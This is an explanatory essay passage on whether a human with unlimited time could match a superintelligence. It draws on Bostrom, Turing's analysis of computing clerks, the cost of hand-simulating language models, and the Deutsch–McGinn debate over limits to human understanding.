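# Could a human with unlimited time do what a superintelligence could? The role of search and verification

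## The comparison: a human with unlimited time and a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. People who write about artificial intelligence disagree about how deep the gap between such a system and a human would be. A thought experiment brings out the disagreement. If an ordinary person had immortality, lasting health, as much paper as he wanted and no deadline, could a superintelligence accomplish anything that he could not eventually accomplish?

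If a human with unlimited time could do everything a superintelligence could, then superintelligence only saves time, though perhaps an enormous amount of it. Otherwise, intelligence provides something that more time does not. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on what superintelligent systems could and could not do, allows a superintelligence any amount of cognitive ability, memory and computing power but keeps it within the laws of physics. The same limit seems right here, so physically impossible tasks count for neither side.

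"Unlimited time" can mean two things. Literally, it means no time limit, so an immortal human could finish any task that takes a finite number of steps. It can also mean a very long but finite time, such as a million years, which is longer than recorded history but too short for many calculations. Some arguments work only if the time is literally unlimited.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". He concedes that this description is vague, and he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

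A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At 10,000 times human speed, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that 2025 hardware is already fast enough for the 10,000-fold speedup. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in a row for each neural spike, it would still run 10,000 times faster than a brain. This argument covers only the speed of the hardware, not how to write the software.

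An emulation running at a million times human speed does a million years of human thinking in one year. An immortal human could do the same thinking in a million years, so he should be able to match a superintelligence that is only faster than him on any task where time isn't limited. Often, though, it is. Bostrom notes that to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a replacement. Living longer doesn't give the immortal human any more time to act before the cup lands.

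The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) objects that speed cannot be sufficient for superintelligence, since very fast calculators have existed for decades. This objection fails against Bostrom, because a calculator cannot do all that a human intellect can do. But Wilks is right that speed only multiplies abilities that are already there. A transhumanist *FAQ* gives the example of a dog's brain, which would not become equivalent to a human brain no matter how much anyone sped it up. The *FAQ* leaves open whether the human brain stands in the same relation to some better kind of mind, saying only that some people think so.

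A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If one person in 10 billion has the ability of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 such people alive at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, suggests that a single mind of comparable speed could do at least as well as any collective, because collectives lose effort in communication and can only share out work that divides into parts. By that argument, the immortal human could do all of MegaEarth's jobs one after another. The notes mention variety as a possible exception, since the members of a group know different things and try different approaches, but add that one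 fast mind could also vary its approach over time. That reply is less convincing for one ordinary person, who may well keep the same blind spots however long he works on a problem, and who would not gain Einstein's ability just by living longer.

The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom argues that such a difference is possible by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of these animals reasons abstractly to any great extent. He infers that human achievement depends heavily on particular features of human brain architecture. He also cites congenital amusia, which leaves otherwise normal people unable to recognise a simple tune, as a sign that some talents need dedicated circuitry.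 There may then be talents for which no human has the circuitry. These comparisons show that known minds differ in more than speed and numbers, but they don't show that a further step of the same kind is possible beyond the human level.

Bostrom thinks there are probably problems that only a superintelligence could solve, though he has no proof. These problems would have many interdependent parts and lack "independently verifiable solution steps", so nobody could solve them piece by piece. He suggests that some kinds of strategy, art and scientific breakthrough might be examples.

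### Which human, and with what help

The weakest version of the immortal human has only his brain. Working memory holds four or five chunks of information at a time, and by one estimate that Bostrom cites, an adult brain's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, roughly 125 megabytes. Once that memory is full, he must forget one thing for each new thing he learns, so he would spend most of a million years relearning what he had forgotten.

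Paper removes that limit. The human can put a calculation aside and resume it a century later, and he can keep indexes and indexes of the indexes. With enough paper, he can carry out a machine's computation by hand. Paper does not increase the number of things he can hold in mind at once, but the physicist David Deutsch denies that this puts any idea permanently beyond human understanding.

Ordinary computers, meaning ones that run programs he has written or could follow, would help a human a lot if he had a million years, but hardly at all if his time were literally unlimited, because he could work through the same programs on paper. Companions no smarter than he is would catch his mistakes and bring some of the variety he lacks.

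The answer changes most if the human is allowed to build an AI. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, what it can do by first building something better. All three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. Bostrom says present-day humanity has it too, assuming people will eventually create some form of superintelligence.

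An immortal human who is allowed to build a superintelligence therefore needs to succeed only at that project, and can then hand over everything else. This makes the answer nearly trivial, except that he still has to find a program that works and get it to do what he wants. Whether he could find one is disputed. *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (Häggström, 2015) discusses an argument by the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt, who accepts that a superintelligent program exists somewhere among all possible programs but doubts that anyone can find it. Häggström, a mathematician, is more optimistic, partly because natural selection found the human brain without foresight.

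The main version of the thought experiment forbids the human from building an AI, since otherwise it would test the AI's abilities instead of the human's. The ban also has to cover improvements to the human's own brain, which are another way of creating a more capable mind first. This ban is hard to define precisely, because the human could write an ordinary program that searches for better programs, and after a thousand years it might find one smarter than its author. The ban makes sense only if it also forbids using that program.

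### The Omega exit

A variant on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, shows how much depends on such terms. Omega, the forum's stock name for an enormously powerful being, places a person in a simulated universe where resources never run out and the Sun shines forever. Omega gives him eternal youth and a computer holding all current human knowledge, with every paywall and cipher removed. He must become smart enough to escape. Omega tells him only that there is a way out and that someone like Omega would find it easy.

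The exit might be a place, a law of physics that anyone who knew the equation could see how to use, or a bug that crashes the simulation, and nobody has hidden it on purpose. A superintelligence would find it after exploring a few thousand of the options most obvious to it. The person may summon companions no smarter than he is, and Omega punishes him if he ever stops trying sincerely. One reader, who did not expect to think of a way out himself, proposed summoning people, having as many children as possible and building a society. This is ingenious because the limit on intelligence applies to the companions he summons, and a child may be smarter than its parents. The rules given in the story also don't expressly stop him from building an AI on the computer.

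The story isolates one reason a person might fail to find such an exit. He has all the time, materials and information he needs, and he will know the exit when he is through it, but he may never think of trying the right option. The story is not evidence that such exits exist, because its premise is that a superintelligence would find one easily.

### What time might buy

Accomplishing a task can take several different abilities, and time helps with some more than others. Suppose the task is to find a drug for a new infection. Part of the work is computation, such as predicting how a molecule will fold, and more time allows more steps to be carried out. The immortal human also has to understand the immunology. A slow student with a century to spare can get through a great many textbooks, but that doesn't show he could understand every textbook. Then he must generate a candidate drug, either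 by insight or by writing down molecules one after another, and the second method needs only time.

The human must also recognise a good drug. A list of every possible molecule includes the cure, but it includes far more useless substances and poisons. To tell them apart, he needs trials, or a theory good enough to replace them. Finally, he must act soon enough, because a cure that arrives after 400,000 years is too late for the patients who needed it.

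A superintelligence might be ahead on any of these five, but a lead on one is only weak evidence of a lead on the others. A person who could eventually carry out every computation might still be unable to tell which ones were worth doing.

### Candidates, checkers and a combination lock

Four terms help distinguish generating an answer from recognising a good one. A candidate is any possible answer, such as a proof, design, plan or program, before anyone knows whether it is good. A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, including a person's judgement. Verification means establishing that a given candidate is correct or does what is wanted. Locating means picking out the good candidate from a collection that contains it.

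A combination lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 candidate codes, from 0000 to 9999. Tugging on the shackle checks a code and takes perhaps five seconds. Someone who knows nothing about locks can therefore open it within fourteen hours by trying every code without stopping to sleep. A locksmith who can feel the dials catch may need two minutes, so skill saves time here but isn't necessary to open the lock.

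If the lock has no shackle to tug, a printed sheet of all 10,000 codes is useless. It contains the right code, but a person searching it can't tell which one that is, even with unlimited time. A faulty checker causes a different problem. A wrong code may open a worn lock, and the searcher would then accept a code that the lock's owner didn't set. Passing a check doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, and the gap between the two tends to be wider when the checker is somebody's opinion.

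The lock also shows how the two readings of unlimited time differ. At five seconds per code, trying every code on a twelve-dial lock takes about 160,000 years, so a person with a million years could finish. A thirteenth dial raises the total to about 1.6 million years, which is too long. With literally unlimited time, the person could finish regardless of the number of dials.

### Three answers

The first answer is that time is enough. Humans made every discovery in today's textbooks, mostly in small steps, and the immortal human could keep taking such steps indefinitely. A mathematician commenting on Häggström's post says that only experts can read some research papers, but that "there aren't any results that only smart people can understand." People who hold this view can accept that a superintelligence would reach every result first, and that this might be decisive in a war or a market,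 but they deny that it would reach any result a patient human never could.

Others hold that a human could never do some of the things a superintelligence could, even with unlimited time. They argue that a dog would not learn algebra by living longer, and that it would be a coincidence if the first species able to do science were also able to do all of it. Bostrom allows that people may lack the intelligence even to conceive of some of these tasks. Proponents cannot easily give an example, because people cannot describe a problem they cannot conceive of, and this makes the position hard to support or refute.

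According to the third answer, unlimited time is enough only for problems where the human can check a proposed solution. If he has a reliable check, he can make up for a lack of insight by trying candidates until one works, as with the lock. Otherwise he may write down the right solution without recognising it. Someone who favours the first answer will reply that checking is a skill that improves with practice. Someone who favours the second will say that the problems people care about most, such as how to govern a country, have no reliable check. And if the human has a million years instead of unlimited time, even a reliable check doesn't guarantee success, because he may run out of time before he reaches the right candidate.

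## Carrying out a machine's computation by hand

The strongest argument that unlimited time is enough is that a person could carry out the superintelligence's computation by hand. A superintelligence running on a computer works by taking a huge number of very simple steps. A person with pencil and paper can do each of these steps, so with unlimited time he can do them all and arrive at the same output. This argument does not depend on how clever the person is. It goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who designed his imaginary machine by thinking about what people do when they calculate.

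### Turing's clerk

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and businesses and governments employed many thousands of them. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked what such a clerk can possibly do during a calculation.

The clerk writes symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. He uses a finite number of different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. He can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Turing's example is a very long mathematical paper that refers back to Theorem 157767733443477. A reader can't recognise that number on sight and has to compare it with another number figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

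The clerk's next action depends on the symbols in front of him and on his "state of mind". Turing assumed that only a finite number of states of mind matter, and he split the work into steps too simple to divide further. In one step, the clerk changes a single symbol or moves his gaze a limited distance, and he may also change his state of mind.

Turing gave a second version of his argument that doesn't rely on the clerk's state of mind, which a reader might suspect contains something no mechanism could have. In this version, the clerk does only one step at a sitting, then leaves and forgets it. Before he leaves, he writes himself instructions for doing the next step and writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper therefore hold everything the calculation needs. The immortal human can use the same method to finish a long calculation, even though he will have forgotten its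 beginning many centuries before he reaches the end.

### The Turing machine and the Church-Turing thesis

A Turing machine does the clerk's work mechanically. It has a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, a finite number of internal states and a table of rules. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to print or erase, the direction to move and the next state. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, leaving a blank square after each digit. It has four states: in the first it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first.

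Turing also showed how to write any such table as a single whole number, which for this example has 47 digits. Because a table is a string of symbols, one machine can have another machine's table on its tape. Turing described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine and prints whatever that machine would have printed. Modern computers work on the same principle, with a program in memory instead of a table on a tape.

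The Church-Turing thesis is named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who independently reached an equivalent result in 1936. It holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for a method to be effective. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, produce the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, be simple enough for a human to carry out with only paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity.

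One effective method is the truth table, which tests whether a logical formula is true in every possible case by trying each combination of true and false for its variables. Each extra variable doubles the number of rows, so, as with the dials on the lock, a formula with enough variables would take more than a million years to check by hand. The table is always finite, though, so a person with unlimited time could finish it.

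Nobody has proved the thesis as a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal idea. The main evidence for it is that several very different definitions of computability turned out to cover exactly the same functions, though critics point out that they could all share the same mistake. The thesis is that a machine can do whatever the clerk can do by rote, but the argument about the immortal human relies only on the converse, that the clerk can do whatever the machine can. This is much easier to establish, because a Turing machine's table is already a list of exact instructions that a person can follow without any insight. Turing wrote in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine".

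Unlike a human, a dog can't follow a machine's table of instructions at any speed. On this argument, the same kind of gap can't exist between humans and a superintelligence, as long as the superintelligence is a computer program and only outputs count.

That last condition would fail if a superintelligence ran on some physical process that no Turing machine can imitate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy, and Turing's analysis of clerks doesn't settle it. Today's AI systems meet the condition because they run on ordinary digital computers.

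### Questions no computer can settle

There are also questions that no program can answer, however intelligent. Turing proved that no machine can determine for every machine, given its description, whether it will ever print a given symbol. The better-known version is the halting problem, which the logician Martin Davis formulated in the early 1950s. The problem is to find a method that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

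To see why no such method exists, suppose that a program H always gave the right answer. Someone could use it to write a program D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H's output says it will do, so H is wrong about D and cannot be a program that always gives the right answer.

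Unlimited time doesn't let the clerk solve the halting problem. If he runs a program by hand, he will see it halt if it ever does, but if it never halts, he will at no point be entitled to conclude that it never will. However long he works, he will have completed only a finite number of steps. Logicians have described an accelerating Turing machine that completes infinitely many by doing each step in half the time of the one before, so that the whole series takes only twice as long as the first step. Such a machine could settle the halting problem, but it is purely theoretical. A group led by István Németi suggests that a computer exploiting gravity's effect on time might do something similar without breaking known physics. If a superintelligence could build one, the clerk could not reproduce its results by hand.

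Otherwise the halting problem limits both equally. Skill still matters, because people can often prove that a particular program halts or doesn't. Turing noted that it might be possible to work out any given number of figures of a closely related sequence, but that after enough of them an "essentially new method" would be needed. A superintelligence might find new methods much sooner than a human would, but if it finds them by running a program, a clerk running the same program by hand would get them too.

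### The cost in years

Parameters are the numbers a language model acquires in training, and the active ones are those it uses for any given piece of text. Language models produce text in word-pieces, which are short words or parts of longer ones. For each word-piece, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a model with 49 billion active parameters does about 98 billion operations.

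Suppose the clerk takes ten seconds over each operation, including finding the right sheet of paper, and never sleeps. Each word-piece takes him about 31,000 years. In a million years he can process 32, including those in the question as well as the answer. A question of twelve word-pieces therefore leaves room for a reply of about twenty, or one sentence.

Training a model takes far more computation than using it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A person doing one operation every ten seconds would need about 6 × 10^18 years, more than 400 million times the present age of the universe. Eight billion people sharing the work perfectly would still need about 800 million years.

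None of this matters if the human has unlimited time, since both numbers are finite. But if the human has only a million years, hand simulation is useless for almost any purpose, even when the model is not a superintelligence.

The arithmetic also helps with a question from the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*. Bostrom points out in note 14 of his book that humans can solve every computable problem by slowly carrying out the steps of a Turing machine. Is a quality superintelligence then just radically faster than a human, and so no different from a speed superintelligence?

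If time is unlimited and only the output counts, it seems to us that the distinction disappears. But a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is a mind that does human thinking quickly. An emulated clerk running at a million times human speed would still need eleven days to produce one word-piece from the model with 49 billion active parameters. To keep up with the model, he would have to run millions of times faster still, and he would spend all that speed following the model's program. If he used the same speed for his own thinking, he would have many more human thoughts about the problem, but Turing's argument doesn't show that he would ever reach the answer that way.

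### Slips of the pencil

An effective method gives the right result only if the person following it makes no mistakes, and the clerk will certainly make some. If he makes one error in every 10,000 operations, which would be a low rate for a bored person, he makes about 10 million errors per word-piece. Many would be harmless, such as a wrong final digit in a number that hardly affects the output. But in a long logical proof, a single wrong symbol can invalidate everything after it.

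A person computing by hand can guard against mistakes by doing each operation several times and keeping the majority answer. With seven attempts, the result is wrong only if at least four of them are. There are 35 ways to choose four attempts out of seven. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, all four attempts in a given set are wrong with probability (1/10,000)^4, so the chance of a wrong majority is about 3.5 in a quadrillion.

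| Attempts at each operation | Expected wrong results per word-piece | Years per word-piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 million | 31,000 |
| 3 | 2,900 | 93,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 155,000 |
| 7 | 0.0003 | 217,000 |

These figures assume that slips are independent, meaning that a mistake on one attempt doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. They also leave out slips in counting the votes. The clerk can guard against those by keeping seven separate ledgers and counting the votes afresh for each one. A miscount then spoils one ledger, and the other six outvote it at the next step.

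People sometimes argue that any error rate above zero makes an endless task certain to fail, because a fatal mistake must eventually happen. This argument comes up in debates about AI time horizons, which measure how long a task, timed by how long it takes a skilled human, an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The argument is correct if the error rate stays fixed. Even if the clerk attempts everything seven times, he should expect a wrong result about once every 2,900 word-pieces, and infinitely many over an endless task.

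But he can lower the error rate as the work goes on, because two extra attempts per operation cut the chance of a wrong majority by a factor of more than 2,000. Suppose he makes seven attempts at each operation for the first word-piece, and adds two more every time the total number of operations grows tenfold. Each new stretch of work is about ten times as long as the last, but its error rate is thousands of times lower. The expected number of errors therefore shrinks from one stretch to the next, and its total over the whole endless task is less than 0.001. GPT-4's training has 200 trillion times as many operations as one word-piece, but 17 attempts at each operation would make even a single wrong result very unlikely.

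A majority vote doesn't catch systematic mistakes. If the clerk learned at school that seven eights are 54, he will write 54 on all seven attempts, and the vote will be unanimous. The same thing happens if he misreads one of the program's rules, or miscopied a parameter at the start and has used it ever since. More attempts of the same kind only make him more confident. To catch the multiplication mistake, he has to do the sum in a different way, such as adding up eight sevens, or ask a companion who went to a different school. Even then, he can't be sure that no mistake is common to all his methods. We think this is a more serious threat to a very long calculation than random slips, because no formula gives the number of checks that would be enough.

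### Where the program comes from

So far the clerk has had a program to follow, which someone must have supplied. If a superintelligence gives him its own program, he can reproduce its work, but only with superintelligent help. The main version of the thought experiment forbids this, because running a superintelligent program is still using an AI, even by hand.

Hall's paper on self-improving AI quotes Turing's 1950 estimate of the work needed to write an intelligent program. Turing was producing about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that about sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the program if none of their work had to be thrown away. One person would need 3,000 years, a tenth of the time the clerk needs for a single word-piece, so typing the program would not be the obstacle for an immortal human.

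The proviso about the wastepaper basket matters most, however, because it assumes that the programmers know what to write. Turing himself thought a quicker method desirable, and the developers of today's language models write a fairly short training procedure instead of writing the parameters by hand. The computer then adjusts the parameters to fit an enormous quantity of text. The immortal human could follow a training procedure on paper if he had the text and some 10^18 years. But following GPT-4's procedure would only give him GPT-4, and to get a superintelligence he would need a procedure that produces one. He could instead write out every possible program in turn, but he would then have to recognise the right one.

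We don't think hand simulation proves that a human with unlimited time could do what a superintelligence could. Turing's analysis shows that a human can execute any program, but not that they can find the program worth executing. Most of what we would call intelligence may have gone into finding it.

### Whether the clerk understands

The other objection is that the clerk needn't understand anything he produces. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes back answers that read like a native speaker's. He understands neither the questions nor the answers, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

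The usual answer, the systems reply, is that Searle in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know any Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that his head would then contain two minds, and that the one that understood Chinese would not be Searle's.

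Both sides of this dispute agree that the man following the rules doesn't understand Chinese. Searle thinks nothing in the room understands it, and his critics think something other than the man does. On either view, an immortal human who spends 31,000 years computing one word-piece by hand learns nothing about immunology from it, even if the program is designing a drug.

For some tasks, the clerk doesn't need to understand the calculation. If it ends with a correct recipe for a drug in plain English, he can follow the recipe, and the drug will work just as well as if he understood why. But he will find it harder to catch mistakes. An engineer who calculates a negative weight for a beam knows that something has gone wrong, but the clerk doesn't know that the number represents a weight. And if the task was to understand something, such as why the drug works, copying symbols won't accomplish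 it. He could run the program for longer and have it print an explanation, but he would still have to understand that explanation himself.

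## Whether every idea is within human understanding

A clerk who works through a program by hand may end up with an explanation he can't follow. If he has time, he can look up the terms, try examples and come back to it in a century. The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans can understand anything that any other being can, so the clerk would always understand the explanation eventually. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that some true theories may be permanently beyond human understanding, and that people have already met a problem whose solution they will never grasp.

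### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) contrasts the enormous reach of scientific theories with the precarious, local way in which people create them. Astronomers know what happens in the core of a star, though nobody has been near one. In Deutsch's view, such knowledge starts with guesses. Kagach, in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, a companion to the book, explains that someone meets a problem, guesses a solution and criticises the guess. Art, philosophy and mathematics grow the same way. Criticism can only remove bad guesses, so nobody becomes certain that a surviving guess is true.

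Deutsch calls a being that can create explanations a universal explainer. He thinks a being can either reach any explanation in principle or create none, and he puts animals in the second group. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Patel describes a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the handle, which looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch answers that animals inherit very sophisticated programs for coping with surroundings they have never seen, and that a program for jumping onto branches could also work on door handles. He says that telling a scary story round a campfire takes much less programming, but that it is creative and no cat can do it.

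David Deutsch argues that nothing is beyond human explanation in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply. If Rees means that human brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch says, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that humans lack something no automation could supply, Deutsch considers this "just another claim that the world is not explicable". He adds that people who accept a realm only superhumans can explain need never have given up the myth of Persephone, whose yearly journey to the underworld explained winter to the Greeks.

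In the interview, Deutsch also considers aliens whose brains have a special part for grasping some concept. He argues that this part can only be a kind of computer, since it receives signals from the rest of the brain and sends signals back. An artificial device could calculate the same signals, and a human with the device attached would have the concept too.

The immortal human can't use this remedy, because in the main version of the thought experiment he isn't allowed to improve his own brain. He could calculate the device's signals on paper, but the rest of his brain would never receive them. The argument therefore shows at most that engineers could turn a human into someone who understands the concept, not that an unaltered human would come to understand it by thinking for longer.

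### Computing and explaining

Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, apes have adequate hardware but still can't do science, so humans must owe their science to the program their brains run. But even if a brain could run any program, the one it actually runs may not be able to create every explanation.

A participant in the forum discussion makes a similar point with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out its value for the inputs 5 and 5 in ordinary digits. He says he could probably compute it with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that he still wouldn't understand the result, because understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world and being able to reason further with it.

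alanf, a forum user who defends Deutsch, replies that Deutsch's claim isn't about computation at all. Deutsch allows that there may be levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, which would make no sense if running any program were enough. This answers the charge of confusion, but it also costs Deutsch his best evidence. The Church-Turing thesis gives strong support to the idea that one machine can compute whatever another can, and nothing comparable supports the idea that one mind can explain whatever another can. In the book, Deutsch himself only "tentatively" assumes that the human abilities he has in mind arrived together in a single jump.

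alanf also asks where a limit on understanding would come from, if speed and memory don't impose one. Another participant suggests that people can't wipe and reload their brains, so innate structures may constrain every thought they have. He mentions the innate grammar proposed by the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Kant's view that the mind imposes its own categories on whatever it perceives. He adds that finite memory puts a ceiling on the concepts a person can entertain, so that a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. The reply is that people can create as much memory as they need, and the immortal human does have unlimited paper.

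Writing ideas down doesn't completely remove this limit, because people also forget. Suppose a person needs an hour a year to keep each idea fresh and has 5,000 hours a year for study. He can never keep more than 5,000 ideas fresh, so a theory that required 6,000 at once would remain beyond him however long he lived. Summaries do help, however. Mathematicians use theorems whose proofs they have forgotten, and few theories seem to draw on thousands of separate ideas at once.

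### The driving licence

Patel asked Deutsch whether the village idiot could have created the theory of quantum computing, the field Deutsch founded. Patel cited a national literacy survey in which, by his account, 21 to 24% of Americans fell into the lowest band and couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether the theory of universal explainers is wrong if these people can't explain quantum computing.

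Deutsch accepts that some people have brain damage severe enough to stop them understanding quantum computing. But he thinks a quarter of the population is far too many for brain damage to explain, so the difference must be in "software", which for him includes a person's ideas, interests and wishes. He gives the example of Brett Hall, who lectures on his work and has often said he would like to speak Mandarin. Hall's brain could manage it, but he will never want it enough to learn the language. Several of Deutsch's own relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Deutsch argues that people who can't read a driving licence are in effect from another culture, and would have to learn much more about this one than its language before they could understand quantum computing.

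Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, which suggests that people differ in hardware. Deutsch replied that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Adults might unknowingly respond to some feature of appearance that twins share. This is possible, but he offered no evidence for it, and Patel's explanation is simpler.

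Even so, the evidence from twins doesn't settle the question. If genes make some people learn ten times more slowly, an immortal slow learner would still eventually learn the same things. The literacy survey measured what people could do after an ordinary education, not after 10,000 years of one. The example of Deutsch's relatives is also weak evidence, because nearly every healthy child learns a language but very few people learn quantum mechanics. Better evidence would be a healthy, motivated person with excellent teachers who made no further progress for decades.

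Another problem is where universality begins. If a person with an IQ of 130 can understand everything given enough time, can a person with an IQ of 90, 80 or 70? Anyone who draws a line has to explain why people just above it can understand every idea given enough time, but people just below it never can. If universality instead comes in degrees, some other mind might have more of it than the cleverest human.

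Computing has a sharp line between universal machines and the rest. A calculator that can only work through a fixed list of sums is not universal. If it can also store results and use them to choose its next step, then with enough memory it can compute anything any computer can, and further features only make it faster. Deutsch puts the corresponding line for explainers below the whole range of healthy humans, so on his view IQ affects only how quickly people learn. But nobody has proved that a person is universal, as mathematicians can for a particular machine.

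### Cognitive closure

*Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and a human may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot. McGinn writes that the power to represent the world "is not all or nothing". He credits the idea to Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Fodor's term for the idea was "epistemic boundedness".

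McGinn's example of a mystery is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it. This directly answers Deutsch, who treats "humans can't explain it" as if it meant "it has no explanation". Deutsch can still object that it is arbitrary to believe in explanations nobody can examine. That objection is a good reason to keep working on a problem, but it isn't evidence that the work will succeed.

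A mind that can't form certain ideas might not notice this limit. A participant in the forum discussion remarks that if there is something no human can think of, all anyone can do is notice confusion. McGinn thinks confusion can be informative. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain many of the things it saw, but it might still sense that they needed explaining. It would stay puzzled forever. He thinks people are in this position with consciousness.

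McGinn gives two main reasons. First, people can observe their experiences through introspection, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Second, a full theory of that dependence would have to cover bats, so anyone who understood it would also understand what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, which McGinn thinks no human can do. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He also notes that the philosopher John Locke, who died in 1704, thought the true science of matter would always be beyond human minds, and that Locke now looks wrong.

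Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, accepts that some things may be beyond human understanding but finds McGinn's case that consciousness is one of them embarrassing. He says an unaided brain probably couldn't grasp long division, let alone calculus, and that people manage both because they do much of the work on paper. He is unimpressed by the comparison with a monkey that can't understand electrons, because the monkey can't understand the questions either: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." He asks McGinn for an example of any creature that definitely understands a question and definitely could never understand the answer. Bats don't count, in his view, because McGinn assumes without argument that humans can't conceive of bats' experiences.

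Dennett also uses Chomsky's and Fodor's views on language to argue against them. Both have praised the human ability to parse, and so presumably to understand, infinitely many grammatical sentences. Dennett asks why people could not then understand the sentences that best state the solution to the problem of consciousness. But parsing a sentence does not guarantee understanding it. Most English speakers can parse "every compact Hausdorff space is normal" without having any idea what it means. They can look up each term, and then the terms in its definition, but whether they would then understand the sentence is the point in dispute.

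Dennett's point about the monkey is stronger in the thought experiment. When the immortal human is asked for a drug that cures an infection, he understands the question and will know what counts as an answer, so he can be no worse off than McGinn's puzzled mind. The tasks that Bostrom thinks people may be unable even to conceive of are a possible exception.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) distinguishes two possibilities that McGinn conflates. People might be unable to represent the right theory at all, or they might be able to represent it but never feel that they grasp it. Quantum physics may be an example of the second. Dennett recalls the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that nobody understands it, yet physicists use it every day to make accurate predictions. A theory that the immortal human can write down and use is good enough for making a drug or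 a machine, even if it never makes sense to him.

### Five variables at once

Some ideas might be beyond human understanding because they have too many parts to hold in mind at once. Working memory holds only a few items, and *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* gives similarly low limits for how many things a person can relate in a single decision: two for most two-year-olds, three for most five-year-olds and four for young adults.

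The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues looked for the upper limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all with experience of this kind of data. Each problem had a bar graph of made-up results on an everyday topic, and participants had to pick the wording that made a description fit the graph. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. A third variable, such as icing, might change how much stronger the preference was, and so on.

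Each variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took eight bars. To make sure they were measuring complexity rather than the amount of reading, the researchers compared it with a pair of two-way interactions that also took eight bars in total. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, a later study that used the same kind of task, explains that nobody can interpret such an interaction correctly from only some of its variables.

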